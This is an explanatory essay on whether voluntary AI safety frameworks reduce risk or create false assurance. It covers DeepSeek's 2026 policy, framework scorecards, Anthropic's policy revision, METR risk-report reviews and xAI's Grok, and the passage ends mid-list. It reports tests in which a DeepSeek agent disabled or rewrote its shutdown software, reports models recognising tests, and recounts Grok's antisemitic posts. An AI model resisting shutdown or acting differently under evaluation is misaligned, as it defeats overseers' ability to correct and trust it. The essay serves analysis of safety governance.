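# Does spreading partial safety practices to less careful AI developers reduce risk or hide it?

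## What the question asks and the two answers to it

On December 3, 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it intends to manage the gravest risks from its models. The summary is a frontier safety framework, which is a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. The American company Anthropic released an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic writes that AI risk governance should be "exportable". In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute noted that DeepSeek still had no published framework, and the experts who grade AI companies for the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek an F.

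DeepSeek adopted much of the form. It will test new models for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control, meaning a system that people can no longer steer or shut down. It will place each model in one of three tiers for each danger. These rules matter more because DeepSeek releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A downloaded model does not include the content filters on DeepSeek's own servers, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains, so the company has promised to retest a model with the filters off before it releases the weights.

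Other parts of the policy are missing or weak. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than numerical limits, and it has not committed to publishing the full analyses behind its decisions on the strongest models. An ethics committee must approve the riskier open-weight releases, but its members are DeepSeek staff, who invite outside experts when they see a need, according to Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A model that is weaker in some area than the best open-weight model already available falls into the lowest tier for that area, and DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures. Each time a rival releases a more dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek can therefore release a wider range of models without extra review.

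This is partial adoption, which means taking up some parts of a safety practice, or its form without the work that makes it effective. It matters most in a less careful developer, meaning one that would spend little on safety if no one supplied or demanded it. DeepSeek fitted that description in July, when the Future of Life Institute attributed the company's rating mostly to Chinese regulation and saw little safety leadership from the company itself. The December policy may be the start of a change. The stakes depend on the developer's baseline risk, which is the risk its systems would pose without the practice.

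People who watch partial safety practices spread to less careful AI developers tend to give one of two answers. Some hold that a little protection is better than none. Others hold that a partial safety practice makes a dangerous system look safe, so people use the system more and check it less.

### The case that some protection is better than none

A developer with a high baseline risk has the most to gain from simple measures, because many of its failures are ordinary ones that it could prevent without new science. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

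Simple measures greatly reduced shutdown resistance in tests of DeepSeek's models. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested the company's V4.1 Flash model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise a test, so its behaviour in normal use may differ. ChinaTechNews reports a similar drop in an evaluation by another group, Concordia AI, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. That rate is still high, and the filters don't protect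 people who download the weights, but customers who were going to use the hosted model anyway are better off with them.

The argument extends beyond immediate failures, because even a thin safety policy needs people to carry it out. DeepSeek now has a committee of at least seven people with a say over releases, and it requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of the teams that release them. By the time a much more dangerous model arrives, those people will have run the tests and argued over the results at least once. How much this helps is uncertain. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters in other industries, warns that a safety culture "is not an instrument to be deployed", but it also cites evidence that team training can improve safety substantially where it helps staff get past hierarchy and rigid roles. The claim that partial practices build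 useful habits is therefore plausible where the new staff can actually delay a release, and much weaker where the company has gained little more than a committee.

Voluntary practice also gives lawmakers something to build on. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. Most such work remains voluntary, they write, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. The clearest case is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires a document that AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likens to the policies companies already had. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the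 code's other main document, the model report, as basically a system card, the safety write-up that companies were already releasing with new models. California also passed a frontier AI law in 2025, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect its implementation to matter well beyond the state. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues more generally that governments need not start from scratch and should build on practices already emerging in industry. Microsoft has an obvious interest in rules that resemble what it already does, but an official writing a testing requirement is still better placed if several companies have tried one.

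### The case that partial adoption misleads

A critic of partial adoption can accept nearly all of this and still object that the visible part of a safety practice changes people's beliefs more than it changes the system, and that people act on those beliefs. False assurance is the belief, produced by a safety practice or by claims about one, that a system is safer than it is. It takes different forms in the developer, its customers and its regulators.

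Inside the company the trouble is decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what its staff do. Executives who have approved a framework and seen a test report can come to think the danger is handled, and move money and attention elsewhere. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that even leading firms with formal frameworks often lack any system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. Such a company has no regular way to learn that its framework is wrong. Outsiders struggle to see the gap. Assessors for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks as published but could not tell how far the companies had implemented them. Where the assessors did record substantial implementation, they relied on a company's own survey answers.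 *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) includes a similar case. Scale AI, a data company that also evaluates other developers' models, earned credit for a safety benchmark about weapons of mass destruction, but the scorers found no evidence of safety evaluations for its own product, Donovan.

Customers know less about a model than its developer does, and few can test a large one properly, so they look for signs that somebody else has. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that claims about the safety of language models became generally acceptable because people were persuaded by visible practices of testing and correcting models, although the underlying tools cannot provide the guarantees people want. DeepSeek's policy drew a similar response within a day. An article on the Sina Finance portal by 前沿装备志 (2026),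 *DeepSeek划AI安全红线，买它家的模型会不会更靠谱了？*, asked whether DeepSeek's models were now a more dependable purchase. The article, which carries a notice that an AI generated it, told business readers that the published rules should reassure them, because any model they obtained would have passed the assessment for its tier. But the policy governs future releases, so it is not evidence about models that readers already had. ChinaTechNews reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that foreign buyers may still need to run their own tests before high-risk uses. One machine-written article does not establish what buyers came to believe, but it shows how easily a company's safety policy can be taken as proof that its product is safe.

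A regulator with a small staff has to decide which companies to inspect, and a company with a safety framework and a committee looks like a low priority. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute judged that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match their companies' conduct, and that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to actual practice. A regulator who relies on those commitments anyway will inspect the wrong companies. Lawmakers can make the same mistake on a larger scale if they conclude that the industry is already governing itself.

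### How one practice can reduce risk and hide it

The two arguments can both be true of the same practice. Exposure is how widely and in what settings people use a system, and so how many chances it has to do harm. In the simplest case,

harm = exposure × failure rate.

Suppose a system fails 10 times in every 10,000 uses, and a partly adopted safety practice reduces this to 7. Users, impressed by the practice, believe the figure is 3. The practice has cut the failure rate by 30%, but it has also led users to believe the rate is less than half its true value. Whether total harm rises or falls depends on how much more they use the system.

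| | Uses | Failures per 10,000 uses | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the practice | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| With it, same use | 10,000 | 7 | 7 |
| With it, use up 20% | 12,000 | 7 | 8.4 |
| With it, use up 43% | about 14,300 | 7 | 10 |
| With it, use up 60% | 16,000 | 7 | 11.2 |

The benefit is gone once use has multiplied by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. In general, a practice that cuts the failure rate by a fraction r loses its benefit once use grows by r/(1 − r). Extra use therefore cancels weak protections more easily than strong ones. Growth of 11% cancels a cut of one tenth, but use has to double to cancel a cut of one half and grow tenfold to cancel a cut of nine tenths.

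Even well-informed users may take more risk because something has become safer, which is called risk compensation. False assurance leads them to take more risk than they intend. Suppose users will accept 10 failures in total. If they knew the true rate was 7 in 10,000, they would stop after about 14,300 uses and be no worse off than before. If they believed the rate was 3 in 10,000, they would continue to about 33,300 uses and suffer about 23 failures.

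The formula counts every failure as equally bad, but a customer who trusts a model may move it from drafting letters to making payments, where each failure does more harm. It also ignores where the new users come from. If the 6,000 extra uses in the last row would otherwise have gone to a rival product, total harm rises only if that rival failed fewer than 2 times in 10,000. Growth also counts against a safety practice only if the practice caused it. V4.1 Flash did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 models in several of Fangcun's tests, and in the week after its October release it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where it processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (the units of text that models read and write). But the AsiaOne report mentions performance and low operating costs as the reasons for the attention DeepSeek's models get, and nothing in it suggests that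 the safety gains attracted this use.

### Better than what?

Much of the disagreement comes from people making different comparisons. Someone who defends DeepSeek's policy usually compares it with DeepSeek in July 2026, when the company had no published framework. By that comparison, the policy looks like a gain unless false assurance cancels the benefit.

Critics often compare partial adoption with full adoption, and partial adoption loses that comparison almost by definition. The comparison helps show which missing parts matter, but it is a poor reason to oppose a practice when nobody was offering the full version. It is also not clear that any developer has the full version. Anthropic had the best overall grade in the July index, a C+, and the Future of Life Institute described the leading companies' frameworks as having "weak teeth".

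The hardest comparison is with a stricter rule that partial adoption may prevent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated among American lawmakers is much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and that passing it could shut out stronger regulation later. A voluntary practice could have the same effect as a weak law if legislators took it as a reason to wait. In the earlier example, suppose that a strict rule would reduce failures from 10 to 4 in 10,000, and that settling for the partial practice, at 7, would prevent the rule from passing. With use held constant, the partial practice is then the worse choice only if the rule had a better than even chance of passing. The European code suggests the opposite effect, since voluntary frameworks there were used to build a stricter regime.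 Tests of a model cannot settle which of these will happen, because that depends on politics.

### Safety-washing

The usual accusation against partial adoption is safety-washing, which means misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company puts safety first. The word is modelled on greenwashing, which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in the 1980s to describe hotels that saved on laundry by asking guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake. Scholl (2022) proposed the AI version that July in *Safetywashing*, though at least one person who worked in AI ethics remembers hearing it in 2018. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use it more narrowly, for gains in general capability that researchers present as progress on safety. Scholl guessed that the hotels' towel signs do slightly more good than harm, so the same practice can both help and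 mislead. A company can also give false assurance without intending to, and DeepSeek may sincerely mean its policy and still leave its customers too confident.

One weakness of the analogy with greenwashing is that AI safety is harder to measure than carbon emissions. An outsider can measure a company's emissions and compare them with its advertising. Environmental claims are less clear-cut than this suggests, but there is at least a quantity to argue about. People don't agree on what adequate AI safety would be, so a charge of safety-washing can amount to a complaint that a company prefers a different approach. Some people who use the term worry about this themselves.

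For AI, the quantities in the harm formula are mostly unknown. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-enabled scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but systematic data on their frequency and severity remains limited. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes laboratory failure rates harder to trust. Older industries have had longer to collect data. Hospitals record deaths and complications after surgery, chemical plants report accidents and emissions, and casualty figures from factory fires are hard to dispute. Nuclear security has fewer events to count, but governments faced the same choice of whether to share safety technology with rivals they did not trust. In all of these fields, some organisations have adopted safety practices only in part or in name. The fields also differ from AI in important ways. For example, a user can copy an open-weight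 model and remove its safeguards far more quickly than anyone could copy a chemical plant and remove its safety valves.

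## Voluntary safety frameworks since the Seoul summit

DeepSeek published its safety framework more than three years after Anthropic did, and about a dozen other developers published theirs in between. Because the documents are public and dated, they are the clearest record of a safety practice spreading from more careful AI companies to less careful ones.

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. He later joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy. His essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes the original hopes: that companies would hurry to build the safeguards they had said they needed, if only to avoid embarrassment; that regulators would find it easier to require what companies already did; and that public tests would help people agree on how dangerous the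 models were. He writes that a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal, though many people assumed it was.

Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed on May 17, 2024. Days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, a group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) covers 18 of the signatories. Twelve had published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the commitments.

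The deadline seems to have mattered. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025 (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025). But the commitments carried no penalty, and a third of those 18 companies missed the deadline and published nothing afterwards. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no framework.

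### What a framework contains and what late adopters leave out

A framework is mostly a set of if-then rules. The company names the abilities it fears, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, sets a capability threshold for each, and tests new models against those thresholds. If a model crosses one, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further, such as filters against misuse and enough security to prevent theft of the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues, in a November 2025 update to their report, list these as the common elements, along with options such as restricting access or pausing. A complete framework also specifies who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and who can stop a release.

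In May 2025, Anthropic applied its rules to Claude Opus 4, releasing the model with a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, while still working out whether it had crossed the threshold that required them. The framework worked as its designers intended, because doubt about the tests led to more protection.

Stelling and colleagues, then all at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored what the twelve frameworks promise against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a researcher looked for particular promises in the text and gave a score between 0%, for no mention, and 100%, for the highest possible standard. Firm promises earned more than phrases like "we may consider". Two more researchers then reviewed all 780 scores. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them and setting limits,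 safeguards, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

| Company | Safeguards | Governance | Identifying risks | Analysis and limits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 49% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 35% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 20% | 15% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 12% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 25% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
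| Amazon | 23% | 21% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 5% | 16% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 8% | 18% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 12% | 7% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

Late adopters fall furthest behind on safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had frameworks before the Seoul summit, average 35% on safeguards, while the other nine companies average 16%. The gap is smaller for identifying risks (27% against 13%), governance (32% against 19%) and analysis (23% against 15%). The most extreme case is xAI, which matches Google DeepMind exactly on identifying and analysing risks but scores 5% on safeguards against Google DeepMind's 27%. Describing a danger is easier than promising to act on it, so this is roughly the pattern one would expect if some companies were copying the form of a framework.

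Publishing late doesn't fully explain the low scores, though. On governance, Google DeepMind scores below seven companies that published after it. Some parts are missing from almost every framework. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk is 0%, and seven of the twelve companies score 0% on internal audit. No company reaches 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, and hardly any commit to looking for dangers they haven't already listed.

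The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. But they also calculate that a company copying the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. On governance alone, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Most of these companies could therefore raise their scores a great deal by copying text that rivals have already published.

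Another weakness of the scores, which matters for the charge of false assurance, is that they measure whether a promise is present. A company can promise to set a threshold and then set it too high to catch anything. The scores are also too low for companies with good unpublished practices and too high for those that ignore their own frameworks. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

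Companies have an uneven record of keeping their promises. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary pledges in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. Weight security is expensive and, unlike a watermark, hard for outsiders to see. Part of the gap may exist only because companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their weights. Weight security is still essential, because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove many of the other safeguards.

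### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than safety frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts each graded the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

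| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
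| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

(OpenAI's score of 2.28 out of 4.3 appears as a C in the institute's tables and as a C+ in its text.)

Five of the six domains grade what companies do, plan or disclose. The sixth, "Current harms", comes closest to measuring outcomes, but it relies largely on safety benchmarks and publicly reported incidents. The institute warns that benchmarks miss much of the real harm and treats a good result as a minimum. The grades also don't adjust for exposure. A company with hundreds of millions of users will face more lawsuits than a small one, even if its product fails less often.

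The table only weakly supports the idea that better frameworks go with less harm. The three companies with the best framework grades also have the best grades for current harms, but the same underlying care, or larger budgets, could explain both. The pattern does not hold further down the table, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework but got a C- for current harms, while Meta got a C- for its framework and a D- for current harms.

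The graders also warrant some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That is a fair point about filters, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published framework.

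One of the experts accused companies of safety-washing by "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. Even the top three had serious gaps. No company had run controlled trials of whether its current flagship model helps people to do harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. A ranking can make safety-washing worse, because the top company can advertise its position without mentioning that its grade was a C+.

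### When a rival's weak safeguards become the baseline

Careless companies can also influence careful ones. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) refer in their frameworks, some only by implication, to the risk a model adds beyond what rivals' models already pose. Such a company may weaken its own safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones.

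These clauses became broader and more common as frameworks spread. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind added a similar condition in February 2025 and OpenAI in April. OpenAI's terms are the strictest. It must confirm that the rival's model really has reached that level of danger and that its own change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. DeepSeek applies the same reasoning when it places models weaker than the best available open-weight model in its lowest tier.

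The reasoning is somewhat persuasive for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already download an unprotected model, filters on a second, equally capable model may inconvenience honest customers without stopping anyone. But this holds only if the terrorist knows about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions, since a would-be attacker may, for example, just use the best-known product.

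The reasoning fails for accidents because total harm depends on how much a product is used. Suppose a leading company handles 100,000 uses with 4 failures in every 10,000, and a small rival handles 10,000 uses with 10 failures in every 10,000. Together they cause 40 + 10 = 50 failures. If the leader relaxes its safeguards to match the rival's, the total becomes 100 + 10 = 110. The same weak safeguards cause ten times as many failures at the leader as at the rival because the leader handles ten times as many uses.

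A company that wants to use such a clause also has to know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. Anthropic could not settle how capable its own Claude Opus 4 was. Williams and colleagues add that even accurate judgments could lower standards over time, because each company could reasonably call its own small step negligible while the steps add up across the industry. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it may cut its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

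By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided the most demanding promise in their frameworks, a pledge to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. Some of them pointed to what competitors might do. This does not prove that less careful developers caused the retreat, because a company under commercial pressure has its own reasons to drop such a pledge and can cite a careless rival as a respectable excuse.

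### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic's retreat was the best documented. Its earlier policy tied each capability threshold to required safeguards, and many readers took this as a promise to stop training or releasing models if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, from February 2026, turns the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself commits to publishing risk reports on its models and a roadmap of safety goals that it considers ambitious but achievable.

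Karnofsky defends the change partly from experience inside the company. He argues that the old policy worked well when it set a difficult but achievable target. He credits it with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which took cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He doubts this would have happened without a public goal. But many people understood the next level of the policy to require protecting the model weights against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, and he expected rivals to treat such a pause as an opportunity.

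Karnofsky says staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had could have badly damaged the company. He does not think they made unreasonable calls. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can itself produce false assurance, because it gives a company a powerful reason to find its own models safe.

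A critic who replied to Karnofsky called the revision a broken promise. The critic conceded that the text had always allowed for changes, but said that on more than a dozen occasions Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, and that people who predicted a retreat had been dismissed and insulted. The critic had also told employees for years that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable. The critic doubted even the success story, guessing that about ten hours of effort would get past the safeguards of basically any model, a minor obstacle for someone serious about building a weapon, but admitted to having thought about the matter for only about five hours.

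The two sides agree that Anthropic could not realistically meet the old security goals in the time it was likely to have. Some people therefore relied for more than two years on a pledge that the company was never likely to keep, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would. On that reading, the revision removed some false assurance, and it reduced actual protection only if the pledge would ever have stopped a release. Karnofsky believes no frontier company would pause for long because of such a policy. The critic gives little reason to doubt this, and is angrier about having been told that a company would.

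One of the Future of Life Institute's experts judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A less careful developer that copies version 3.0 would have to publish reports and goals, but neither would have to be good. Karnofsky acknowledges this, but argues that a company that had promised to pause only for show would have dropped the promise as soon as it became a burden, and so discredited the whole idea.

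### The race to the top

Karnofsky hopes instead for a version of the "race to the top", an idea Anthropic has popularised. If a leading developer shows that it can be careful and still succeed, customers and recruits will expect the same care elsewhere, and rivals will have to match it. Karnofsky used to picture companies competing over the text of their policies. He now expects a few companies with committed staff to do good work under a loose policy, and the rest to feel pressure to match "the visible aspects" of that work.

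That is close to a definition of partial adoption, and whether it helps depends on how well outsiders can tell good work from an imitation. The change has some merit, because risk reports are easier to compare than promises. There are also signs that public comparison influences companies. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index after it published a more detailed framework. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey drew little or no interest at first, whereas most of the companies answered the latest one. But xAI, which had answered before, did not.

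The main objection to the race to the top is that pressure to become safer does not make every developer safe enough. Competition works best on faults that customers notice. When a model is unreliable, customers complain and the company fixes it within days, but they have no comparable way to notice that a company has never tested whether its model helps people make pathogens. The race has also been slow. Meta published its first framework 17 months after Anthropic, and DeepSeek took more than twice as long as Meta. When a single careless developer could cause the harm, the speed of the last company matters more than the average, and by that measure the race has not yet produced a result.

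### How far a leader's own report can be trusted

Outsiders are supposed to judge companies by their risk reports, so it matters how much a good report can establish. Anthropic lets METR review parts of its reports. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development.

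In its next report, in August, Anthropic argued that there was also a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR assessed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low because the models have limited abilities, the conclusion will stop holding as they improve.

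The reviewers of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had read the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had good reasons to keep some details private, and the report lists limitations, such as the possibility that the company's models recognise tests more often than it believes. But a careful outsider who read only the public version would still have come away too confident, at least about the monitoring.

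METR's further review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold gives little warning if the company and its reviewer can disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

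These reviews suggest that partial adoption can both reduce risk and hide it. They show that even a leading company's documents can give more assurance than the evidence justifies. But they exist because Anthropic shared confidential material and let critics publish their assessments. For the October review, the company could veto publication or redact any part, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing. A less careful developer can publish similar risk reports without external review, leaving readers with no independent check on them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires external review only at a very high level of capability. Karnofsky explains that the company has little experience with such reviews and wants to be sure it can find suitable reviewers before committing to them.

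### Whether voluntary practice prepared or delayed the law

The frameworks' clearest success is that lawmakers have written them into law. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The duties behind the code have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to impose similar duties from January 2027. In July the Future of Life Institute listed Illinois's SB 315 alongside these two state laws as in force or about to take effect.

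Laws that rely on the frameworks also keep some of their weaknesses. Under SB 53, the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fine should discourage companies from ignoring their published frameworks, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to write "may consider" instead of "will". The European code leaves less room for this because it sets criteria for a framework's contents.

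The law has influenced the frameworks in turn. As the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions, but four of the five also weakened their pledges to pause. Karnofsky writes that lawmakers have not come close to requiring a pause or any specific ambitious safeguard, and that the policymakers he has observed care a great deal about whether a measure would slow the industry down. They find it much easier to require what companies already do. Voluntary practice therefore helps lawmakers act but also limits what they will require, so any promise the leading companies drop becomes harder to turn into law.

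No one can say with confidence whether lawmakers would have moved faster without the frameworks. In 2023, when political interest in strict rules was near its height, a voluntary scheme may have given some of them a reason to wait. Karnofsky's account suggests instead that political will faded for other reasons and the frameworks preserved part of the agenda. The laws fit his account better, since so much of their content comes from the frameworks, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that lawmakers would have written a stricter law without them. Anthropic's revision could sway regulators either way. They might conclude that the companies' talk of strict safeguards meant little, or that the companies have now admitted they cannot keep the risk low without regulation.

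Companies continue to sign voluntary declarations. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as The Next Web reported that month in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth". The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Companies lost points in the SaferAI study for this kind of wording. The Seoul commitments set a date for publishing a framework, and most of the companies that signed eventually published one. The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and Google and Meta, which both signed in Seoul, did not sign it.

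## xAI's safety framework and the record of Grok

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Its chatbot, Grok, answers people in private and replies publicly on the social network X. The company signed the Seoul commitments, and it published four versions of a safety framework between February 2025 and June 2026. Over the same period Grok failed in public several times, so the company's promises can be compared with what its product did. xAI now belongs to SpaceX and does business as SpaceXAI.

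### A draft that exempted the next model

xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) came out in February, the month of the Paris summit. It borrowed its outline from earlier frameworks. METR's *Common Elements* (2025) checked it and other new policies for the parts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already shared, such as capability thresholds.

The draft covered two dangers, malicious use (especially for weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure) and loss of control. xAI listed public tests for each with example limits, and left the actual limits to a later version. The example limit on a test of practical virology was 15%. Expert virologists average 22% on that test, and the best models of the time already scored 35%, so xAI presumably meant the limit to apply to a model with its safeguards switched on.

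xAI made one firm statement in the draft, that safeguards would be "adequate only if" Grok's results stayed within the stated thresholds. But the draft covered only "future models not currently in development". This exempted Grok 4, the company's next major model, which by xAI's later account had been in training since about September 2024. xAI also promised an updated version of the draft within three months but missed that deadline, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out and Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

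### Grok 4 and the antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too eager to please" and that the company would fix the problem. Later that day he and his team presented Grok 4 for an hour without mentioning the episode, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

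People first suspected Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. A post-mortem on July 12 attributed the posts to a different set of instructions. On either account, a few lines of text were enough to produce them. Willison relayed Ian Bicking's remark that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into Nazism, which suggested that xAI was looser about safety in general.

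xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, which xAI calls a "model card" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). An outside tester soon published a report, *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), and noted on July 15 that xAI had added simple keyword filters, which stopped none of the methods described in the report.

No framework applied to any of this, because the final version did not exist yet, the draft exempted Grok 4, and neither version mentions hate speech.

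### The final framework and its two limits

Six weeks after releasing Grok 4, on August 20, 2025, the company published xAI's final *Risk Management Framework* (2025) together with xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The framework now covered models that people were actually using, which was a real gain over the draft. It also set two numerical limits:

- Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in a set of biology and chemistry queries that xAI built with the biosecurity group SecureBio.
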